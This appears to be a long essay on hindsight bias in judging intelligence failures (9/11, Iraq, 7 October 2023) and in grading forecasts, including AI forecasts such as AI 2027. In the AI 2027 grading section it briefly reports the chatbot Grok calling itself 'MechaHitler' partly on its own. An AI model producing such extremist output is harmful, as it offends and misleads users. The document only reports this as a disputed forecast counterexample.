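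Heuer recommends that overseers ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the information available, though he claims only that this may help. The National Academies also favour creating conditions that counter hindsight bias in intelligence work, and cite a procedure that Arkes developed for physicians.

### How Americans remembered the risk of terrorism

Politicians and voters who judge an inquiry's findings may also misremember how dangerous the world once seemed. In November 2001, 973 Americans estimated the likelihood of various events in the next twelve months, such as being injured in a terrorist attack (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*). In a follow-up about a year later, people's judgments had changed in line with their experiences, but they did not recognise how much, and their memories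 of their earlier judgments showed hindsight bias (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*).

The United States suffered no second attack on the scale of 11 September that year, so hindsight bias would make the fears of 2001 seem smaller than they had been and the precautions harder to understand. Medical News Today (2005) reports that having participants relive their emotions did not reduce the bias. Fischhoff advised people to judge past decisions from historical records instead of their own memories.

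Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, found that more than half of their respondents said their assessment of the risk had not risen after the September 11 attacks. They call this hindsight bias, because such an attack had previously seemed unlikely and its probability very uncertain. Their evidence is weaker than that of Fischhoff and his colleagues, because Viscusi and Zeckhauser had no estimates from before the attacks to compare with the answers. A respondent who had expected a major attack since the 1993 World Trade Center bombing may have been telling the truth.

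Even people who remember the risk accurately might not assign blame fairly. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that the blame people assigned after an attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, but hardly at all on how likely it had been. This pattern is closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias.

### How the 9/11 Commission dealt with hindsight

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 opens its chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* by acknowledging "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight" and quoting Wohlstetter. The report also describes some of the noise. In spring 2001 the CIA repeatedly warned that Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in earlier plots, was planning an attack. One intelligence report said he would strike in a country that analysts thought might be Israel, or perhaps Saudi Arabia or India.

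Some warnings did concern the United States. According to *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a national intelligence estimate of July 1995 predicted attacks there and named civil aviation as a vulnerable target, but it also named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids and sports arenas. A reader who knows what happened will notice aviation in what was, for an official in 1995, a long list of places to protect.

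The 9/11 Commission's best-supported criticisms concern mistakes that officials could have avoided without guessing the target. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they took part in the hijackings. An auditor could have identified this delay as a mistake even if the plot had failed.

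The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* reports that the commission attributed the hijackers' success above all to American leaders' failure to imagine an attack on that scale. This criticism is more vulnerable to hindsight bias, because an attack is easy to imagine once it has happened. The commission supported it partly by noting that officials had long had methods for anticipating surprise attacks, including listing ways an enemy might strike and watching for signs of each. Officials had not applied these methods to aircraft used as weapons, and investigators can check this in the files.

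### Were the failures visible beforehand?

In 2003, before the commission reported, Malcolm Gladwell criticised earlier accounts of the attacks. According to a summary by Kaedrin, he thought that both Senator Richard Shelby's report and the book *The Cell* showed creeping determinism. *Connecting the Dots* (Gladwell, 2003) begins with the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Egyptian troops had been massing near the Suez Canal, but the Egyptian army had already mobilised nineteen times that year without going to war. Gladwell also notes that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 unassigned leads. These figures are useful because accounts of the successful plots usually omit them.

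The judge Richard Posner made a similar argument against the commission itself in a 2004 review, and later in his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He argued that hindsight makes it easy to find missed opportunities and tempting to blame them on how agencies are organised. The attacks might instead have succeeded because of luck, the plotters' skill and the huge number of possible targets. He thought the commission's account gave little support to the reorganisation it recommended.

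In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that organisational failures were real and that people had identified them before the September 11 attacks. She examined a dozen studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from the 1990s and early 2001, which had made about 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. The government had taken no action on almost four fifths of them. Hindsight can't have influenced the recommendations, because they predated the attacks. Zegart also counted all of them, not just the ones that later looked prophetic.

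Zegart has strong evidence that the agencies had known weaknesses, but weaker evidence that fixing them would have stopped the hijackers. Some of the recommendations may have been impractical, and a well-run agency can still miss a plot. Posner could therefore be right that the attacks were hard to prevent, even if Zegart is right that the agencies worked badly.

### Iraq and the opposite mistake

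In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The inquiries that followed had to explain a false alarm, so hindsight drew attention to ignored doubts rather than to warnings.

The CIA believed that Iraq had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. Those experts now look like the people everyone should have listened to. If inspectors had found a centrifuge plant, an inquiry might have criticised the same experts for explaining away a warning.

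The lessons of the two failures conflict. After a missed attack, investigators want analysts to draw bolder conclusions from scattered evidence, but after a false alarm they want analysts to demand stronger evidence. According to the Hoover Institution, Congress based its 2004 intelligence reform law largely on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons did not report until spring 2005, after the law had passed.

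Gladwell had warned that correcting one kind of mistake can cause the other. In a passage reproduced by Isegoria, he describes how the psychologist David Rosenhan told a hospital to expect healthy people pretending to be patients. Staff picked out 41 of the next 193 patients as almost certainly sane, but Rosenhan had sent nobody. Later research has cast doubt on Rosenhan's earlier work with such impostors, so the anecdote is weak evidence. The 2004 British inquiry led by Lord Butler provides better evidence. It found that overreaction to previous errors had tended to colour assessments of Iraq, whose nuclear programme British intelligence had underestimated before the 1991 Gulf War.

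### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked Israel from Gaza, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 252. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes what Israeli military investigators found about the hours before the attack. The signs included dozens of newly activated SIM cards and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket forces. Officers found an explanation for each, usually that similar things had happened before without an attack. Leaks from a cabinet meeting had also suggested that Israel might kill Hamas leaders, which would explain why Hamas was nervous.

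Other evidence was reassuring. Michigan Public (2025) reports that at 1 a.m. Israel's security service, Shin Bet, saw Hamas making emergency preparations but also showing restraint. The border had been unusually quiet the day before, which officers took as a good sign. Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* describes a later investigation, which noted that nobody had flagged the quiet as suspicious and concluded that Hamas had used border protests in the previous month to deceive Israel. After the attack, both the protests and the quiet could look like parts of the same plan.

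As at Pearl Harbor, information was scattered. Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) reports that the air force told military intelligence about irregular activity in Gaza, but military intelligence did not tell the air force about the SIM cards. The investigators thought anyone with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. That is plausible, but it depends on how independent the five signs were, since an exercise could have produced several of them.

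The most damaging evidence dates from 2022, when military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack, called it "Jericho Wall" and dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. Army planners expected an invasion through at most eight points on the border, as DW reports, but Hamas had more than 60 routes. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan two weeks after the war began. Ynetnews also reports that Hamas intended to attack in autumn 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but postponed both times. Some earlier "false alarms" may therefore have been preparations for a real attack, though officers had no way of knowing this when they took reassurance from them.

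Hanauer and Connell (2024) argue in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the main failure was in leadership. Junior analysts and border sentries had warned of a large attack. One of them, a non-commissioned officer known as "V", wrote in an email shortly before the attack that Hamas had practised its plan and that Israel needed to be warned. A lieutenant colonel had dismissed V's warnings with the words "It sounds imaginary to me."

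V's email is good evidence that someone foresaw the danger. To judge how seriously superiors should have taken it, an inquiry would also need to know how often similar warnings had been wrong. But the superiors did not have to rely only on the analysts' past record, because V gave reasons that others could check, such as the training exercises.

An expert committee later reviewed the army's own investigations and found that army units had possessed "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but had not raised their readiness, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. All Israel News reports that the earlier investigations had not examined Jericho Wall. The army finished its inquiries in October 2026 and gave V a certificate of appreciation, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

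Benson (2026) points out in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that the military inquiries did not cover political decisions. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65–50 to advance a bill for an independent state commission. The bill still needed three more readings (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026), and by 1 December it had moved to committee for discussion (JNS, *'Change bloc' advances bills reversing judicial reforms*, 2026).

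The delay makes hindsight harder to control because witnesses will have had more than three years to hear other people's explanations and revise their own. Critics quoted by Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, fear that evidence will be lost and testimony will become confused.

### Can hindsight excuse negligence?

Officials accused of missing a warning have a reason to welcome research on hindsight bias. During the 9/11 Commission's hearings, the Heritage Foundation's *Hindsight troubles* (2004) suggested that President Bush had a lot at stake in whether Americans believed his team had done its best "given what they knew". The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* argues that critics exaggerate how well they would have done in the analysts' place. They probably do, but that doesn't show that the analysts did well.

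People's knowledge also depends partly on what they tried to find out. A person is negligent if she takes less care than her position reasonably requires, given what she knew or should have known. The Israeli investigators concluded that there was "no negligence that night", only a rigid mindset. That conclusion may be fair to an officer who received one ambiguous report at 3 a.m. But according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*, the army never briefed its head of operations on an attack plan it had obtained more than a year earlier, which makes the conclusion a weaker defence of the army as a whole.

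Some failures can be identified without knowing the outcome. Ynetnews' *Paga troops never drilled for large-scale assault before 18 were killed* reports that an inquiry into the fall of one border outpost found its soldiers had not trained adequately for a large raid. An inspector could have discovered this on 6 October, the day before the attack. Hindsight may still exaggerate how serious the gap looked at the time, because no army can train for everything, but this army already had the enemy's plan for such a raid.

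Precautions can also be justified when an attack is unlikely. On the night before Hamas attacked, Israeli commanders decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers guarding the Gaza border. Raising it would have been a small burden compared with the possible loss of life, even if repeated on many other nights. The commanders mainly worried that Hamas would notice and realise that Israel had detected its activities. Investigators later concluded that the army could have prepared without this risk. To test that conclusion, an inquiry could check whether Hamas had changed its communications after earlier alerts.

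### Questions for a fair inquiry

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three ways that agencies judge analysis: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds none of them perfect. After a surprise attack everyone knows that the warning failed, so investigators need to look closely at how people worked and what they did with the analysis. They can answer most of the important questions from documents written before the attack:

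- **Who received each report, and when?** Distribution lists and message logs are better evidence than memory. Even the time at which Israel's head of operations learned of the warning signs is in dispute, with press reports giving both midnight and 2:30 a.m.
- **How many similar reports had arrived, and what followed them?** Investigators first have to decide which reports count as similar. In an interview with Klein, Hegarty and Fischhoff (2017), Fischhoff contrasts historians, who treat events as distinct, with behavioural scientists, who group them into classes. Without such a class, nobody can calculate a rate of false alarms.
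- **What other explanations did analysts consider, and what supported them?** An explanation that turned out to be false may still have fitted the evidence better.
- **What precautions were available, and what would they have cost?** The cost should include every occasion on which equally strong evidence would have required the same response.
- **What did existing rules, training plans and earlier reviews require?** If officials ignored these requirements, investigators can criticise them without claiming that the attack was predictable.
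- **Could someone who did not know the outcome have recognised the danger?** Investigators could remove names and dates from the files for the night of the attack and for earlier nights with similar signs, then give them to analysts from another country. If those analysts can't pick out the night of the attack, it is hard to blame the officers on duty for failing to recognise it.

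## How hindsight distorts the scoring of vague forecasts

Someone judging a forecaster's accuracy may have only the forecaster's memory of her predictions, or a sentence that could have meant several things, whereas investigators of a surprise attack can at least read what officials wrote beforehand.

### How a faulty memory improves a score

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to an event that then happens and 70% to another that doesn't. Later she works out her Brier scores from memory. If her memory follows the two lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their students' recollections of the Nixon forecasts, she gets these results:

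| Forecast | Result | True score | Remembered forecast | Score from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Happened | 0.49 | 65.1% | 0.12 |
| 70% | Did not happen | 0.49 | 51.1% | 0.26 |
| Average | | 0.49 | | 0.19 |

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25. Two forecasts that were much worse than that guess now look better than it.

A full record would include good forecasts too. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to half of her events and 70% to the rest. Her true average score is 0.21, but using the same lines, she would calculate 0.095 from memory. If half the events happened for the person who always said 50%, he would remember giving those 72.5% and the others 38.5%, for a nearly as good average of 0.11. He would therefore believe he had done much better than her true score of 0.21.

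These figures are only illustrative, because the lines fit group medians. Individual recollections scatter around those medians, and squaring the errors penalises that scatter, so the average score from memory would be somewhat worse than the lines suggest.

### Words that fit either outcome

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the CIA office that wrote it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

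No attack came, so a colleague who had meant 80% deserved a score of 0.64 and one who had meant 20% deserved 0.04. An attack would have reversed the scores. Because only the phrase was written down, each of them could later sincerely settle on the meaning that suited the result. Kent wanted analysts to tie such words to numbers, so that "probable", for example, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points.

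Other forecasters disagree about these words too. For *How Probable is Probable?* (1982), Fischhoff's co-author Ruth Beyth, by then Ruth Beyth-Marom, asked members of a professional forecasting organisation to put numbers on 30 expressions of probability and found that their answers varied widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por found in 2009 that readers of its sentences tended to choose figures closer to 50%, even when they could look up the definitions.

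Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed in 1986 that people read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes something common, such as snow in winter, than when it describes something rare. If an event seems more likely once it has happened, a reader may also take "a good chance" in a forecast to have meant a higher probability. This is an inference from their result, because their participants read the forecasts without knowing the outcome.

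Vague words don't always protect the forecaster. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark showed people a prediction that an event was improbable, then told them it had happened. The forecaster lost less credibility if she had given a number such as 20% than if she had said "unlikely". Many readers probably take "unlikely" to mean that the event won't happen, whereas 20% explicitly allows for it. "Serious possibility" is safer for the forecaster because it doesn't reveal whether she thinks the event is more likely than not.

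Even a numerical probability doesn't help if the grader ignores it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. No model did, and the verdict is "False", although the forecast allowed a 40% chance of failure. Scored with its stated probability, the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.36.

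### Missing dates and undefined terms

A prediction without a date can never be proved wrong, because it could still come true on any later day. Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich (1993) tested how this affects memory by having people read a diary containing events that confirmed or contradicted earlier predictions. When the predictions didn't specify a time, readers remembered more of the confirming events than the contradicting ones. When they did, the difference largely disappeared. A day when nothing happens is easy to overlook unless someone predicted an event for that day.

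When a forecast contains undefined terms, the grader also has to define them after seeing the result. The same collection of AI predictions includes Elon Musk's remark that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year. The remark was rated "mostly false", with the caveat that uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. By then AI systems could beat any person at some tasks but failed at others that children can do, so the rating depends on which tasks "smarter" covers.

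A critic can define a vague forecast's terms before its deadline. The AI company Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls its imprecision unfortunate and proposes a testable version, with about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic could still object that it meant something else, but the objection would be more convincing before the deadline than after.

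Forecasters have a reason to stay vague. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a future in detail is still valuable. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. A forecaster who predicts only that "AI will become more important" is almost sure to be right. Scoring forecasts only by whether they came true therefore favors the vague one.

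### Excuses for failed forecasts

Even when everyone agrees a forecast failed, the forecaster can argue that the failure shouldn't count. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock lists seven such arguments that political experts used. The examples and tests in the table are illustrations.

| Defence | Example | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions did not hold | "I said sanctions would work if every country joined" | She stated the condition beforehand |
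| Something from outside interfered | An assassination ended a peace process | The forecast excluded such shocks, or her probability allowed for them |
| Almost right | Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point | Other evidence shows that the result was close, and she hadn't been nearly certain |
| Only the timing was wrong | "The regime will fall, just later" | The direction mattered more than the date, and she sets a new deadline |
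| Politics is too unpredictable | "Nobody could have known" | Her original probabilities showed the same doubt |
| It was the right mistake | "Overrating the Soviet threat was safer than underrating it" | She is defending a decision rather than a probability |
| The unlikely thing happened | "I did say there was a 20% chance" | Her 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time |

Tetlock accepted that any of these could be right in a particular case, but he was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed relied on them more than experts whose forecasts had succeeded. If the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 came close to saving communist rule, then experts who had expected the communists to survive were almost right and those who had expected them to fall were almost wrong, but the second group had little reason to bring it up.

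The "almost right" defense can also count against the forecaster who uses it. A forecaster who gave Quebec's independence a 90% chance received a Brier score of 0.81. The close vote suggests that the evidence beforehand supported something nearer 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If so, her opponents shouldn't have been certain either, but she was overconfident.

The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing is harder to judge, because missing by two years is better than being completely wrong. If someone predicts that a technology will arrive by 2009 and it arrives in 2011, a company that relied on the forecast may still be happy with it. A grader can record that the forecast missed its deadline and by how much, but scoring it as a hit is a mistake.

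### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described what life with computers would be like in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, so he was counting the timing defence as success. Even without those 12 predictions, however, his figure would be 78%.

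Outside graders gave much lower marks. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same part of the book into 172 statements and asked volunteers he found online to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who took part rated a little over 40% of the statements true or weakly true. When Armstrong organised a similar exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, volunteers rated more than half of them simply false.

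The two sets of figures for 2009 don't measure quite the same thing. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently, and a successful paragraph split into five statements counts five times. Armstrong's scale also had a middle option for statements the volunteers couldn't decide about. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of over 40 points, and much of the gap probably comes from how generously the graders interpreted the wording.

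Kurzweil predicted, for example, that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct because people carried small computers in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their clothes, and he pointed out that "common" doesn't mean universal. A reader in 1999 might well have pictured computers sewn into the cloth. The sentence allows both readings, and Kurzweil chose between them after he knew which one had come true.

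Armstrong's volunteers had less reason to be generous than forecasters grading their own predictions, but they also knew what had happened. Knowing the outcome can lead an independent grader to read a prediction too strictly, because the technology that arrived looks different from the one she imagines the author had in mind.

People who grade their own forecasts can make their verdicts easier to check by publishing a reason for each one and never editing the forecast's original wording. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does both. Its *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partials and three misses for the ten forecasts from 2025, and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. This is sensible because the success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

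### AI 2027 and its moving grade

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, in April 2025. It drew interest partly because of his earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of that forecast that "He got it all right", then notes some exceptions. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. A three-year error is large in a forecast covering five years, but a reader with a good general impression of the forecast can easily treat it as a detail.

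In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 more formally. Instead of marking quantitative predictions right or wrong, it estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. A value of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The project put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true.

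| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged within categories first, because they considered computing power less informative about the pace of AI than the capabilities it makes possible. That argument is reasonable, and their method lowered their score, so they don't seem to have chosen it to flatter themselves. But they had come to expect slower progress during 2025, and a lower figure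 fitted that view better.

Measuring pace also involves a version of the timing defence. The authors first ask whether events are "roughly on track" or heading in a different direction, and calculate a pace only if they are on track. The defence is more respectable here because they use the result to change their forecast. At 65% of the predicted speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32, so the story's final stage would begin in late 2027. But they give no rule for when slow progress should count as a different direction.

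Several items were open to more than one reading:

- **The misdrawn graph.** The authors had predicted the length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures. The first is a better test of their reasoning, and the second of what they told the public.
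- **Extreme behaviour.** They had predicted that AI systems in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users prompted them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own. The authors called this a potential counterexample and left it undecided.
- **Frequent updates.** They had said that companies would update their models "frequently", and pointed to the faster pace of releases. A reader who had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining suggested a grade of B or B minus.
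- **Help with research.** Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start. The starting point had moved under the prediction, so the low score doesn't mainly describe slow growth since then.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rated most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule, but admitted that one passage was already true when the forecast was published. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that nobody could grade claims about whether a model was aligned (whether it really had the goals its developers intended) until something went wrong. Almost any ordinary behaviour is consistent with a given description of a model's inner values.

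By August 2026 the grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The new grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the late-2025 figures for computing power and the mid-2025 programming score, which had done badly. They had also begun to estimate the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately.

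Their biggest error was a prediction about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Their survey showed no change, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right about the survey. But forecasters rarely look for faults in a measure that proves them right, and these forecasters did well to report the miss despite their doubts.

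In November the verdict on one part of the scenario changed direction. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The item that had scored 17% concerned the same subject.

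Outsiders can't fully check that calculation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's report because it considered the data proprietary. METR's range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with data on work inside OpenAI and concludes that the scenario greatly overestimates how long a real research task AI can complete. It also finds that the gap grew between June and October. Whether a grader calls the scenario too cautious or far too bold therefore depends on whether they use METR's measure or Naam's.

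The new report also led people to judge other forecasters. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that many of those who now expected faster progress should have changed their minds months earlier. That is easy to believe once the report is out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier statements about their internal progress give his claim some support, but one would also need to know how reliable such statements had been in the past.

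### Scoring before the deadline

Scoring can also be distorted when a forecast has an exact probability, a clear definition and a date. A prediction that a milestone will happen by the end of 2035 can be proved right on any day before then, but it can be proved wrong only when the year ends. A reviewer who scores only the settled forecasts before that deadline will see successes and hardly any failures.

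Suppose Ann and Ben forecast whether each of 100 possible AI milestones will happen by the end of 2035. Ann gives each a 30% chance, and Ben gives each 60%. By the deadline, 30 milestones have happened, ten of them by 2028.

| | Ann (30%) | Ben (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2028, settled forecasts only | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Score after the deadline | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In 2028 Ben looks far better than Ann, because all ten milestones settled by then had happened and he gave them higher probabilities. After the deadline, Ann's perfectly calibrated forecasts score better than his. The early review favours whoever expected more to happen, with or without good reasons.

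In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. Her forecasts still seem too low when someone checks them before all the deadlines have passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after he collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

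The same mistake can make a sound forecast look foolish. In 2008 the US Geological Survey gave part of California less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 within 30 years. One of magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019. Judging the forecasts fairly also requires counting all the places where a large earthquake was possible but didn't happen, which nobody can finish doing until 2038.

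Counting every milestone that hasn't happened yet as a failure creates the opposite bias. Under that rule, a sceptic who gave all 100 milestones no chance would score 0.10 in 2028, slightly better than Ann's 0.13. After the deadline the sceptic would score 0.30, as badly as Ben. Early scoring can therefore favour either side, depending on how the reviewer counts unsettled cases.

The timing of a review can also be biased. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how its author came to review all ten of his qualitative forecasts five months early. He had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and after a run of news about AI proving theorems, he decided that this prediction had clearly failed. When he looked more closely, the failure was less clear. If surprising advances prompt reviews and quiet months don't, forecasters will tend to check their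 records when cautious predictions look worst.

Forecasters who expect an early review may also change what they predict. Lehmann describes related work with Yannick Hoga on forecasters who value a good score now more than a good score years later. These forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance that something happens soon, because they get credit immediately if it does and are penalized only at the deadline if it doesn't. Excluding unsettled questions afterwards can't correct a forecast that someone deliberately exaggerated.

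For honest forecasts, Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it already has an answer. Where possible, it is better to ask for a probability for each year. If Ann had given each milestone a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2028, a reviewer could score that figure in 2028 against all 100 milestones, and the ten that had happened would match the number she expected.

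## What dated prediction records can and cannot prove

A reviewer can score Ann and Ben fairly because both wrote down a probability and a deadline. People can misremember a prediction even if they made it themselves, so the written record has to include everything a later reader will need.

### What to write down

A usable record contains the claim, its probability, the date of the forecast, the deadline, the resolution criteria, the forecaster's reasons and every later revision. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that "AI will soon replace customer service workers". The table shows this remark rewritten, with invented figures, as a forecast that a stranger could score.

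| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The United States will have at least 30% fewer customer service representatives in 2029 than in 2024 |
| Probability | 25% |
| Date made | 15 December 2026 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |
| Resolution criteria | Annual averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, as first published; void if the bureau drops or redefines the occupation |
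| Reasons | Software can answer many routine questions, but companies may keep staff for the difficult ones |
| Revisions | 1 July 2027: 20%, because employment had barely changed |

The new version is narrower than the original remark. If companies moved the jobs abroad, the forecast could come true without AI having replaced anyone. A forecaster who cares about why the jobs disappeared needs a second forecast about the cause, and it is better to notice this in 2026 than in 2029.

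If a prediction record leaves out revisions, a forecaster can quote whichever of her figures looks best. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance for the first 300 days of a year and 90% for the last 65, and it happens. Her final forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, but her average score over the year is 0.53. Recording her reasons also matters, because they let a reader check whether the event came about in the way she expected.

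### Proving that a prediction existed

A forecaster may want to keep a prediction secret until after the event, perhaps because publishing it would embarrass her employer. A hash commitment lets her prove later that the prediction existed before the event. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a digest. One common function, SHA-256, produces a digest of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

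The forecaster takes five steps:

1. She writes the full record in a file.
2. She adds a long random string of letters and digits.
3. She runs the hash function on the record and the string together.
4. She publishes the digest somewhere with a date she can't alter, such as a printed newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
5. After the deadline, she publishes the record and the random string, and anyone can run the same function and compare digests.

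In symbols, the digest is

*d* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the record, *r* is the random string, ‖ means joining them together and *H* is the hash function.

The random string stops people from guessing the prediction. If the record said only "Chance that the bill passes: 35%", a rival could hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. If the string has 128 random bits, each version has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible strings, far too many to try.

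A matching digest proves that this exact text existed by the digest's publication date. It doesn't prove that the forecaster wrote the text or believed it, and it doesn't make a vague prediction any more precise. The forecaster can also lose the random string, or never reveal a prediction that failed.

The independent date is essential. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, use hashes for a more limited purpose, to check that two runs of an experiment used the same documents. They warn that this catches accidental mismatches but gives no security against an adversary. Someone who controls both the documents and the list of hashes can change a document and calculate a new hash for it.

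### One perfect record out of 1,024

Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different ways. Suppose a forecaster writes a record for each possible sequence and publishes all 1,024 digests under different names. Exactly one of the records will be perfect. She reveals that one and says nothing about the others, and anyone who checks its digest will find a match. If a perfect record would look suspicious, she can instead reveal one of the ten records that contain a single mistake.

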